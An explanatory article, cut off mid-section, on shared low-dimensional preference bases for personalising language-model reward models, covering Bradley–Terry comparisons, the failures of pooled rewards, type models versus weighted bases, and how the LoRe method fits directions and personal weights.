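# Shared low-dimensional preference bases as a model of diverse human preferences in language-model alignment

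## What is a shared preference basis?

A shared preference basis is a small set of scoring functions that a whole population shares. Each function scores a language model's response along one preference direction, such as brevity. Each person has their own weights on these scores, and the weighted sum is that person's reward for the response. Researchers proposed this approach because people disagree about which of two answers is better, but the usual way of training a language model on human judgments fits one reward to everybody.

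Researchers disagree about how much the extra weights help. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) treats shared directions with personal weights as the field's standard model, but calls the empirical case for personalising "mixed" because some groups report clear gains over a single reward, while others find that the single reward often does as well or better.

### Comparisons and reward models

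The data are preference comparisons, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt a person chose. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, so that preferred responses score higher. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRe* that comparisons are most useful for qualities such as helpfulness, where nobody can easily write down the right output in advance.

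To get from scores to choices, nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change it. Doubling every reward keeps their order but makes the choices more predictable. Fitting a reward model means finding the parameters under which the recorded choices are most probable.

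The reward function is usually a language model with a new last layer. The language model turns the prompt $x$ and response $y$ into an embedding, $e(x,y)$, which is a vector with 4,096 entries in the model that Bose and colleagues build on. The last layer then turns this vector into a single number, the reward. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of the entries, so it measures how far the embedding lies along one direction in the embedding space.

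A fitted reward model can steer a language model without changing it. In best-of-N sampling the language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead alters the language model, so that it writes high-reward responses more often. Kang uses a common formula for the altered model:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}$$

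Here $\pi_0$ is the language model before steering, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the reward changes it. Either way, the steering does not account for anything missing from the reward.

A pooled reward model is a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons without regard to who made them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example of how this fails. One user prefers a formal response to a casual one, another prefers the reverse, and the pooled model gives both responses about the same reward, which reflects the average of the two users' preferences but not the preference of either user.

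### The model

The shared preference basis replaces the single score with K scores, written $\phi(x,y) = (\phi_1(x,y), \dots, \phi_K(x,y))$. These are the basis rewards, and they are the same for everyone. Person $u$ has personal weights $w_u$, also K numbers, which say how much that person cares about each preference direction. The person's reward is the dot product of the two:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

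The Bradley–Terry model then applies to each person separately, with $r_u$ in place of $r$. The rank of the model is $K$. If $K = 1$ and everyone has the same weight, the formula reduces to a pooled reward model.

Multi-objective alignment also adds up several reward functions with adjustable weights, but reward functions such as harmlessness or conciseness are chosen beforehand, and the user supplies the weights. A shared preference basis learns both from comparisons. Other methods sort people into types by demographics or personality and fit one reward function per type. A basis of K reward functions describes a population of K types if each person's weights are 1 for one function and 0 for the rest. Any other weights describe people who fall between the types.

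### An example with brevity and warmth

Suppose K = 2, the two directions are brevity and warmth, and somebody asks a language model what to do about a cancelled flight. Response A is one curt line telling them to rebook in the airline's app, and it scores (2, 0). Response B is several paragraphs long and opens with some sympathy, and it scores (0, 1).

A person with weights (1, 0) cares only about brevity. They give A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 0, so the model predicts that they will choose A with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. A person with weights (0, 1) cares only about warmth. They give A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1, so the predicted probability of choosing A is $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. A person with weights (0.5, 0.5) cares equally about both. They give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.5, so the probability is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$.

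A new response, C, consists of two friendly sentences and scores (1, 2). None of the three people has seen it, but the model can already predict how each of them would judge it.

| Personal weights (brevity, warmth) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Chooses A over B | Chooses A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

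The three reward columns form a small reward table, with a row for each person and a column for each response. The bottom row is the average of the two above it. However many people join, each new row will be some weighted sum of the brevity scores (2, 0, 1) and the warmth scores (0, 1, 2). In matrix form,

$$P = WR$$

where P is the reward table, W holds each person's weights as a row, and R holds the K basis rewards of each response as a column. A table with this property has rank K (or less, if some directions are redundant). The saving is large when the table is. A thousand people and a thousand responses make a million rewards, while with K = 5 the matrices W and R hold ten thousand numbers between them.

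The example also shows how restricting the weights limits the preferences a basis can represent. Bose and colleagues and Lee and colleagues impose a simplex constraint, which requires a person's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) allows any real weights. A person who finds warmth from a machine irritating can then have weights (1, −1), which put A three points ahead of B and give a 0.95 probability of choosing A. A person who prefers brevity very consistently can have weights (2, 0), which raise that probability to 0.98. The simplex constraint excludes both sets of weights, and with these two directions it limits the probability of choosing A to at most 0.88. A basis under the constraint can represent the person who dislikes warmth only if it includes another direction that rewards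 coldness.

Brevity and warmth are illustrative labels. A fitted basis consists of unlabeled columns of numbers, and a direction may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

### What the model assumes

The model assumes that everyone judges responses by the same K scores. If someone cares about British spelling and no direction measures it, their choices based on spelling will look like noise. Each response also has the same scores for everyone, so the model needs two directions to represent two people who both want warmth but disagree about which response is warmer. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption and support it with a psychological study that found five factors behind people's musical preferences. That study makes the idea plausible but isn't evidence about preferences over text.

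The model also assumes that the scores combine linearly. For a given person, a one-point gain in brevity makes up for the same loss of warmth however brief the response already is. The model therefore poorly represents someone who prefers medium-length answers, because any nonzero weight on a brevity score makes their reward rise or fall along the whole scale. The basis would need a direction that scores how close a response is to medium length.

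Finally, the model assumes that a person's weights stay fixed across prompts and over time. The basis rewards do depend on the prompt, so the same sentence can score as warm in one conversation and flippant in another. But a single pair of weights on brevity and warmth can't describe someone who wants brevity in answers about code and warmth in answers about bereavement. The model can accommodate this person by using separate directions for brevity about code and warmth about grief, but each such refinement increases K, the number of directions.

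The model can be useful even if none of these assumptions holds exactly. Under them, a good fit means that a few shared scores account for most of the predictable disagreement between people.

### From film ratings to language models

The mathematics comes from recommender systems. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009), Koren, Bell and Volinsky described the method behind their leading entries in a contest that Netflix announced in 2006. Netflix released more than 100 million star ratings that about 500,000 customers gave to some 17,000 films, covering a little over 1% of the possible customer-film pairs. To predict the missing ratings, the method gives each film a vector of scores on a set of factors and each customer a vector of interests in those factors, then takes the dot product. Such models typically use 20 to 100 factors. In the Netflix data, one factor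 ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious dramas with strong female leads.

Much of the variation in ratings comes from films that nearly everyone likes and from customers who are hard to please, so Koren and colleagues modelled these effects separately from the factors. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* sits 0.5 above average and Joe rates 0.3 below, then the starting guess for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9, before accounting for his particular tastes. In comparisons, Joe's severity cancels because it lowers both sides equally. An item's general appeal does not cancel, and some of the language-model versions include it as a population direction, the part of the fitted reward that all people share. Koren and colleagues also let a customer's interests drift over time, because a fan of psychological thrillers may have moved on to crime dramas a year later. The basic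 language-model versions do not model this drift.

Star ratings are hard to compare across people, since one person's four stars can be another's three. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, used clicks and purchases, and trained matrix factorisation directly to rank items for each user rather than to predict values, as earlier methods had. Collaborative ranking then moved to explicit comparisons. Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, objected that existing theory dealt with combining people's rankings into a single ranking for everyone. They assumed a users-by-items table of hidden scores with low or nearly low rank, in which each user's row determines that user's choice probabilities through the Bradley–Terry model. Because choices depend only on differences between scores, they had to require every row to sum to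 zero; otherwise even unlimited data could not determine a row's overall level.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, studied nearly the same model, with the intuition that each user bases their preferences on a small set of features common to all the items. With $d_1$ users, $d_2$ items and rank $r$, they showed that an algorithm can estimate everybody's preferences from on the order of $r\,\frac{d_1+d_2}{d_1}\log^2(d_1+d_2)$ choices per person. Modeling each person separately would take roughly $r\,d_2 \log d_2$ choices per person. When there are as many users as items, the first quantity grows only with the square of a logarithm, while the second grows faster than the number of items. Park and colleagues also proved that no algorithm could do much better than the first. These results assume low rank without testing it.

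Versions for language models appeared about a decade later. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, attached a lightweight user model to a language model and trained the two together. Two other 2024 methods personalised the reward model. Variational Preference Learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues, encodes a person's past comparisons as a vector and feeds it into the reward model alongside the embedding. PAL, by Chen and colleagues, gives each person an ideal point, which is a weighted mixture of a few shared prototypes, and ranks responses by how close they are to it. Bose and colleagues show that a second variant of PAL is a special case of the linear model.

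In 2025 Shenfeld et al. and Bose et al. published the linear model from the collaborative-ranking papers largely unchanged. Bose et al. cite Lu and Negahban as well as Park et al. for the factorisation $P = WR$, and say that earlier work on language models had neglected it for more complicated methods. By 2026 the model was called reward factorisation, a name Lee et al. use for the whole family of such models. Lee et al. add a probability distribution to represent each person, from which the weights are derived, so that the model includes a measure of uncertainty about people with few recorded choices.

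### Why responses cannot each have a column

The older method learns each film's factors from the people who rated it, which works for Netflix's 17,000 films because each has thousands of ratings on average. This step could not carry over to language models because there are far too many possible responses. Bose and colleagues count a prompt together with a response as one item, and note that language models use vocabularies of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and read texts of 2,048 to 2 million tokens. Even at the low end of both ranges, the number of possible texts has more than nine thousand digits. Nearly every response that a language model writes is new, so nobody has compared it with anything. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) similarly point out in *PersonalLLM* that no single user could give enough feedback to explore the possible responses the way a customer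 can explore a catalogue.

So the basis has to be a function of the text. In the simplest version, which Bose and colleagues use in their experiments, the K scores are a linear function of the embedding,

$$\phi(x,y) = V^\top e(x,y)$$

where V is a matrix with one column per preference direction. Each column is then literally a direction in embedding space. Substituting into the model gives $r_u(x,y) = (V w_u) \cdot e(x,y)$, which means that each person has a reward direction of their own, $Vw_u$, and that all these personal directions lie in one K-dimensional subspace. With 4,096-entry embeddings and K = 5, a person needs five numbers in place of 4,096. More flexible versions put a small neural network on top of the embedding or retrain the language model underneath, as Lee and colleagues do. Their preference directions are still shared scores, though no longer straight lines in a fixed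 space. How to fit V and the weights together is a separate problem, and a harder one than fitting a pooled reward model.

Making the basis a function of the text solves half of the cold-start problem in collaborative filtering, where the system has no factors for a film that nobody has rated and no weights for a customer who has rated nothing. The system can now compute all K scores for a new response immediately, but it still has to estimate a new person's weights from a few choices.

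The drawback is that everything now depends on the embedding. A film's factors could in principle capture whatever made people rate it differently. With a frozen embedding and a linear basis, no direction can capture a difference between two responses that is not linearly represented in $e(x,y)$, even if that difference affects people's preferences.

### The datasets

Testing the model requires data that identifies who made each comparison and includes several comparisons from each person. Four datasets meet both requirements, one with simulated people and three with real people.

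- **PersonalLLM**, from Zollo and colleagues, has 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, and simulates users by giving each one a random weighting of ten existing reward models. The simulated preferences therefore have rank ten at most by construction, and Zollo and colleagues do not claim that they closely resemble human ones.
- **Reddit TL;DR** consists of comparisons between two summaries of a Reddit post, with an identifier for the paid worker who chose. Bose and colleagues keep the 40 workers who made at least 50 comparisons.
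- **PRISM**, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, holds ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries of responses in their own conversations with 21 language models, many on controversial subjects. Each person contributed only a handful of conversations, and Shenfeld and colleagues point out that different people did not judge the same prompts.
- **Community Alignment**, from Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, has 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries, between responses deliberately written to express different values. At least ten people judged each of some 2,500 of its sets of responses.

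## What is lost by averaging people, and what does it cost to separate them?

A pooled reward model learns only how often people choose one response over another. Suppose 60% of people have a reward difference of +2 in favour of response A over response B, and the other 40% have a difference of −2. Each member of the majority chooses A with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, and each member of the minority with probability $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$. If nobody records who made which comparison, the data show only that A wins at a rate of

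$$0.6 \times 0.88 + 0.4 \times 0.12 = 0.58$$

The pooled model reproduces this rate with a reward difference of +0.31, which is a weak preference for A, even though nobody in this population has a weak preference.

The pooled model predicts A for everyone, so it is correct on about 58% of comparisons. A model that used each person's own reward difference would be correct on about 88%. Neither more comparisons nor a more flexible reward function would close the gap. *MiCRo* (2025), which introduces a method for fitting several reward functions at once, proves that any single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error when the preferences come from a mixture of such models. The lower bound on this error grows with the variance between the groups' choice probabilities.

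This loss affects the responses people get. A best-of-N system choosing between A and B always returns A, so 40% of people get the response they would reject in 88% of comparisons. With RLHF, the outcome depends on $\eta$, the strength of the steering. If the language model starts out equally likely to write A or B, a reward difference of 0.31 raises the share of A to 58% when $\eta = 1$ and to 96% when $\eta = 10$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that strong optimisation magnifies errors that look minor in the reward model.

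Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured the effect using GPT-4 as the annotators. They gave two groups different instructions about what to prefer and trained one reward model on the combined comparisons. When the groups were equal in size, the model's accuracy was 67% for the first and 70% for the second. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy rose to 72% for the majority and fell to 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance. Average accuracy weighted by group size is 69% in both cases, so an overall figure can hide the minority's loss.

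Two groups with opposing built-in instructions are an extreme case, but there is some evidence of the same pattern among real people. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on pooled comparisons from PRISM and, separately, from Community Alignment. In both datasets, the trained model tended to favour the chosen response less clearly when the annotator came from an education group that had contributed few comparisons, though averages for small groups are noisy.

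### Pooling does not average rewards

In the example above, the mean reward difference is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 2 = +0.4$, which favours A, as does the pooled estimate of +0.31. If the minority's reward difference were −4 instead of −2, the mean would be −0.4 and favour B. But A would still win a comparison with probability $0.6 \times 0.88 + 0.4 \times 0.02 = 0.54$, so the pooled model would favour A.

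| Population | Rate at which A wins | Pooled reward difference | Mean reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% at +2, 40% at −2 | 0.58 | +0.31 | +0.40 |
| 60% at +2, 40% at −4 | 0.54 | +0.14 | −0.40 |
| Everyone at +0.14 | 0.54 | +0.14 | +0.14 |

This happens because a pooled model averages choice probabilities, which level off as preferences strengthen. At −2 the minority already chooses B 88% of the time, so doubling the strength of their preference adds only ten percentage points. Even if they chose B every time, A would win 53% of comparisons.

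The populations in the last two rows of the table have opposite mean preferences but produce the same data, so no method can distinguish them using only anonymous comparisons of A and B. More generally, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that any deterministic method that learns from anonymous comparisons will put mean rewards in the wrong order for some population, even with unlimited data.

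The mean isn't necessarily the right target. In the Bradley–Terry model, a large reward difference means a person chooses consistently, and people can be very consistent about things that hardly matter to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Their example of the opposite danger is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Pooled training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves the advice for most users but badly hurts the few who need the money.

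With more than two responses, pooled learning behaves like a voting rule. The Borda count of a response is its average probability of beating another candidate response:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks responses in the order of their Borda counts, provided that the model can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average win rate in the data. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the response that wins more often must have the higher reward.

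This order can contradict a direct majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always follows their ranking. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 0.7. If people compare all the pairs equally often, the pooled model puts B about 0.3 above A, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would be 0.4 ahead, so C changes the result even though everyone ranks it below B.

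The Borda count thus favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some people love and others hate. It also depends on which candidates are in the data. Halpern and colleagues note that language models tend to write many near-copies of the same answer, so the mix of candidates is partly an accident of sampling. The Borda count also rewards lying, because if the 60% falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 0.4 and A wins.

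Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that pooling ranks responses in the order of their mean rewards if each person's deviations from the mean are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response (apart from some unusual distributions). Under this condition, no response is more divisive than another. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet it, because the information about the grant is far more divisive than whatever would replace it.

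The Borda result describes an ideal that real reward models only approximate, because they compute every score from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that a reward model that is linear in a fixed embedding can rank two responses in the opposite order to every annotator. This can happen because the same parameters must also fit the other comparisons. Personal weights don't remove this risk entirely, because each person's reward in a linear shared basis is also linear in the embedding.

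### What a separate model for each person costs

One alternative to averaging is to fit a separate reward model to each person's comparisons. This keeps people's preferences from diluting each other, but each person provides far too little data. A linear reward on a 4,096-entry embedding has 4,096 parameters, and Lee and colleagues put the average number of conversations per person in PRISM at 5.7. Even at five comparisons per conversation, the average person would provide fewer than thirty choices. With so few choices, some setting of the parameters will reproduce almost any record, even one made by flipping a coin. A perfect fit is therefore very weak evidence that the model can predict the person's next choice.

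Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance, the two parts of an estimate's expected squared error:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, because the model cannot represent the truth. Variance is the error from having only a limited sample of noisy choices. For an individual, a pooled model has low variance because it is fitted to everybody's comparisons, but its bias is as large as the distance between that person's reward and the pooled reward. A separate model for each person has little bias but high variance, because it is fitted only to that person's comparisons.

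The rank K of a shared preference basis determines how much the model can distinguish between people. With K = 1 and the same weight for everyone, it is the pooled model. With K = 4,096, the directions can span the whole embedding space, so each person can have a separate reward. For values in between, everyone's comparisons help fit the shared directions, and each person's own comparisons only have to determine K weights. Separate linear models for the 1,500 people in PRISM would have 6.1 million parameters, while a basis with K = 5 has about 28,000, of which 20,480 describe the shared directions.

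A rough calculation illustrates the balance. Suppose the directions are known and a designer estimates $K$ unrestricted weights for a person from $n$ of that person's comparisons. When $n$ is well above $K$, the variance of a predicted reward difference averages at least about $4K/n$. (The 4 comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a choice between two evenly matched responses provides a quarter of a unit of statistical information about their reward difference. A lopsided choice provides less.) Suppose also that a population direction captures what people share, that the remaining personal part of a reward difference has a mean square of 4, and that each further direction captures half of what is still missing.

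| Personal directions | Squared bias | Total error with 20 comparisons | Total error with 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.02 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 1.43 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 2.00 | 0.20 |

With 20 comparisons the best number of directions is four, and with 200 it is seven. The bias figures are invented, but the rule behind the table is general. For a given person, another direction is worth adding only if it removes more than about $4/n$ of squared error. If people's preferences differ very little, even the first direction may fall short of this threshold. The pooled model will then predict better than the personal one, even though its assumption that everyone is alike is false.

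A designer could also control variance without limiting rank, by keeping all 4,096 parameters for each person and penalising departures from the pooled reward, so that people with few comparisons stay close to it. But a simple penalty treats all departures alike, while a basis learned from other people's disagreements reflects which departures are likely. A small basis may still leave out a direction that only a minority cares about.

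### Types of people or combinations of directions

Researchers use the word "mixture" for two different models of disagreement. In a type model, which statisticians call a latent class model, each person belongs to one of K groups, and everyone in a group has the same reward function. In a shared preference basis, each person has a weighted combination of K reward functions. Let $d_k$ be the difference between A and B according to the $k$-th function. If $q_k$ is the share of people who belong to type $k$, the rate at which A wins in the population is

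$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_k q_k\,\sigma(d_k)$$

while a person with weights $w_u$ chooses A with probability

$$P_u(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_{u,k}\,d_k\Big)$$

A type model averages choice probabilities, while a combination averages rewards. With the same reward differences of +2 and −4, a population with 60% of the first type and 40% of the second chooses A 54% of the time. A single person with weights (0.6, 0.4) has a reward difference of −0.4, so they choose A only 40% of the time.

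Sorting people into types works well when someone's view on one question predicts their views on all the others. With two political camps, for example, two types describe everybody, and a few of a newcomer's choices are enough to tell which camp they belong to. Types work badly when people's tastes vary independently. If people are for or against each of ten things, such as brevity, warmth and British spelling, in every possible combination, a type model needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ types to cover them, while a basis needs ten directions if it allows negative weights. A type model also assumes that everyone in a group holds each preference equally strongly.

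A basis can also represent types, but it requires estimating more about each person. With little data, the estimate can wrongly place someone who is firmly in one camp halfway between the two. This gives designers a reason to prefer the type model when they have good grounds to expect distinct camps.

Telling a divided population from an indifferent one requires more than one comparison from each person. A wins 50% of the time whether half the population is at +4 and half at −4 or everybody is indifferent. When each person makes the choice twice, 96% of the divided population give the same answer both times, compared with 50% of the indifferent one. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the distribution of types, while one is not.

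Chakraborty and colleagues fit a type model by alternating between two steps. They assign each person to the reward function that makes that person's recorded choices most probable, then refit each function to the comparisons of the people assigned to it. In a test with 60 simulated users from two groups of equal size, every user was in the right group after the fourth round. This was an easy case, because the simulation contained two types and the algorithm was set to find two. With real people, somebody has to choose the number of types, and each reward function is fitted only to its own members' comparisons. After fitting the reward functions, Chakraborty and colleagues train one language model for everybody, using a rule that favours the worst-off group.

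*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) introduces Mix-DPO, which also assumes K types but attaches them to comparisons. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Instead, a response's implicit reward is high if training has made the language model more likely to write it. Mix-DPO trains K such language models, called experts, and calculates for each comparison the probability that each expert's reward produced the choice.

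In the first example, with 60% of comparisons from a type at +2 and 40% from a type at −2, a single choice of A has a 92% probability of coming from the first type. If the same person chose A twice, a model that tracked who made each choice would raise this to 99%. Mix-DPO treats each comparison separately, so it can attribute one person's choices to several experts. That makes sense if disagreement comes from the task, for example if people want different things from code and from poetry, but it's a poor way to learn what a particular person likes. A variant, MoE-DPO, lets the experts' shares depend on the prompt and, optionally, on information about the user.

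### Models that give nobody a position

Some methods represent disagreement without representing the people who disagree. The distributional preference learning of Siththaranjan and colleagues gives each response a probability distribution of rewards in place of a single score. In the simplest version, response $y$ has a mean $\mu(y)$ and a variance $s^2(y)$, and

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(A)-\mu(B)}{\sqrt{s^2(A)+s^2(B)}}\right)$$

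where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A divisive response gets a large variance. But the formula treats the rewards of A and B as independent, so it can't record that the people who love A are the same people who dislike B.

Knowing that a response is divisive can still be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on comparisons that Anthropic had collected from human raters. Some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, so the hidden difference was in their instructions, not their tastes. The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of the prompts when trained only on the harmlessness comparisons, 52% when trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, and 25% when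 trained on both. Distributional models trained on both reduced the 25% to between 13% and 20%, depending on the version, when each response was scored by the pessimistic end of its distribution. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell by about two percentage points. Without the pessimistic scoring, the distributional models did worse than the ordinary model trained on both, at 31% and 32%.

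MixDPO, the method of Imai and colleagues, has almost the same name as Mix-DPO but models something else. It assumes one shared reward and lets the strength of preference vary:

$$P(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\,(r(A)-r(B)))\big], \qquad \beta > 0$$

$\beta$ sets how predictable a choice is, from close to random when $\beta$ is small to nearly certain when it is large. MixDPO learns the distribution of $\beta$ from the data while training the language model. Because $\beta$ is always positive, everyone in MixDPO favours the same response and people differ only in how firmly they favour it. That may fairly describe annotators who agree but vary in care or conviction, but it can't describe users who want opposite things, such as one who prefers formal responses and one who prefers casual ones.

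Imai and colleagues report that on PRISM, MixDPO raised the average preference margin when each demographic group counted equally, while the average across all comparisons stayed about the same. The preference margin is the log probability the language model gives the chosen response minus the log probability it gives the rejected one. A higher average margin is weaker evidence than higher accuracy, because it can come from widening the margin on comparisons the model already ranked correctly.

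These methods differ in what they predict about a particular person. The table uses the earlier population, with 60% at +2 and 40% at −2, and assumes unlimited data. The last column gives each method's predicted probability that a member of the minority will choose A. The correct probability is 0.12.

| Model | What varies | What it varies with | Prediction for a minority member |
|---|---|---|---|
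| Pooled reward model | Nothing | – | 0.58 |
| Distributional preference learning, by Siththaranjan and colleagues | Reward | The response | 0.58 |
| MixDPO, by Imai and colleagues | Strength of preference | The comparison | 0.58 |
| Mix-DPO, by Bohne and colleagues | Type | The comparison | 0.58 |
| Type model, by Chakraborty and colleagues | Type | The person | 0.12 |
| Shared preference basis | Weights | The person | 0.12 |

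MoE-DPO could do better than 0.58 if it had information about users, such as their age or country, that helped predict their group. The last two models learn a user's group from that user's own choices.

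## How are the basis and each person's weights fitted together?

Each recorded choice depends on both the preference directions and the person's weights on them. If the directions were known, a person's weights could be found by ordinary logistic regression on that person's comparisons, and logistic regression could also find the directions if the weights were known. Since both are unknown, a fitting method has to estimate them from the same comparisons. The most direct method is LoRe (low-rank reward modelling), by Bose and colleagues.

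### LoRe step by step

LoRe takes its 4,096-entry embeddings from an existing pooled reward model and never changes them. For each comparison, LoRe needs only the difference between the embeddings of the chosen response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$:

$$\Delta = e(x,y^+) - e(x,y^-)$$

Because the embeddings stay fixed, a researcher can compute them once and store them, and the rest of the fit then takes little compute. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) used stored embeddings of the same size. Fitting its own method, which is related to LoRe, to 200 people with K = 8 took about three minutes without a GPU.

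LoRe then learns the matrix V, with one column per direction, and the weights $w_u$ of every seen user. Multiplying $V^\top$ by $\Delta$ gives K score differences between the two responses, and their dot product with $w_u$ gives the difference between that person's rewards. This difference is called the margin. It is positive when the model ranks the two responses as the person did. LoRe looks for the directions and weights that minimise

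$$\sum_{u} \frac{1}{|D_u|} \sum_{\Delta \in D_u} \log\!\big(1+e^{-\,w_u\cdot V^\top \Delta}\big), \qquad w_{u,k}\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_{u,k}=1$$

The logarithm is the logistic loss, which equals the negative log of the Bradley–Terry probability of the person's choice. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2, so confident mistakes increase it sharply. The inner sum, divided by the number of comparisons, gives the average loss over one person's comparisons, $D_u$. The outer sum adds these averages, so everyone counts equally however many comparisons they made. LoRe enforces the simplex constraint on the right with a softmax, which exponentiates K unrestricted numbers and divides each result by their total.

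Bose and colleagues minimise the loss with Adam, a standard version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter. They choose K from values between 2 and 50 by testing which best predicts a validation set. Their released code differs slightly from this description. According to Eldagla and colleagues, it alternates between updating the directions and the weights, and it includes an optional penalty that keeps the basis close to the last layer of the original reward model.

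One update shows how the two sets of unknowns interact. In the example with the cancelled flight, the curt response A scored (2, 0) for brevity and warmth, and the sympathetic response B scored (0, 1). Suppose the current estimate of someone's weights is (0.5, 0.5), and this person chooses B. The score difference, chosen minus rejected, is (−2, 1), so the margin is −0.5 and the model gave this choice a probability of only 0.38. Gradient descent pushes in proportion to the shortfall, which is 0.62:

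- The push on the weights is $0.62 \times (-2, 1) = (-1.24, 0.62)$, so brevity loses weight and warmth gains it.
- The push on column $k$ of V is $0.62 \times w_{u,k} \times \Delta$. With equal weights, both columns move by the same amount towards whatever distinguishes B from A in the embedding.

The surprise could mean that this person values warmth more than the model assumed, or that the basis scored the two responses badly. One comparison isn't enough to tell which, so the update adjusts both the person's weights and the basis. Over many comparisons, other people's choices help to separate the two explanations. The basis columns keep moving in the same direction if people with very different weights also choose responses like B unexpectedly often, but if only this person does, changing their weights can account for most of the difference. Each person moves a column in proportion to their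 weight on it, so people who don't care about a direction have little influence on what it measures.

Fitting can exploit any difference between chosen and rejected responses, even one unrelated to people's preferences. Eldagla and colleagues found that the data preparation in LoRe's released code stored chosen responses as plain text but rejected responses as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. Every column of V then converged on the direction that detects this punctuation. This inflated held-out accuracy because the held-out comparisons had the same flaw.

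### Where the search starts

The loss is convex in the weights when V is fixed and convex in V when the weights are fixed, so gradient descent on either one alone cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The loss is not convex in both together. Suppose a fit with K = 2 has found brevity in the first column and warmth in the second. Swapping the columns, along with everyone's weights, gives an equally good solution. Halfway between these two solutions, both columns contain the same mixture of brevity and warmth, and everyone has weights (0.5, 0.5). This is a pooled model, and it fits worse than either solution, which could not happen if the loss were convex in both together.

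A fit that starts exactly at this midpoint stays there, because shifting a person's weight between identical columns changes nothing, and columns with equal weights get the same update. The columns need different starting values to become different directions, and a poor choice can still leave the fit close to the pooled model.

Shenfeld and colleagues blame this structure for unstable training, in which the outcome depends heavily on the starting values and people's weights can end up carrying no information. Their method, PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), takes its starting values from the data. It arranges the choices in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. An entry is 1 if the person preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second. The model assumes that the underlying probabilities have the form

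$$P = \sigma(W\Phi)$$

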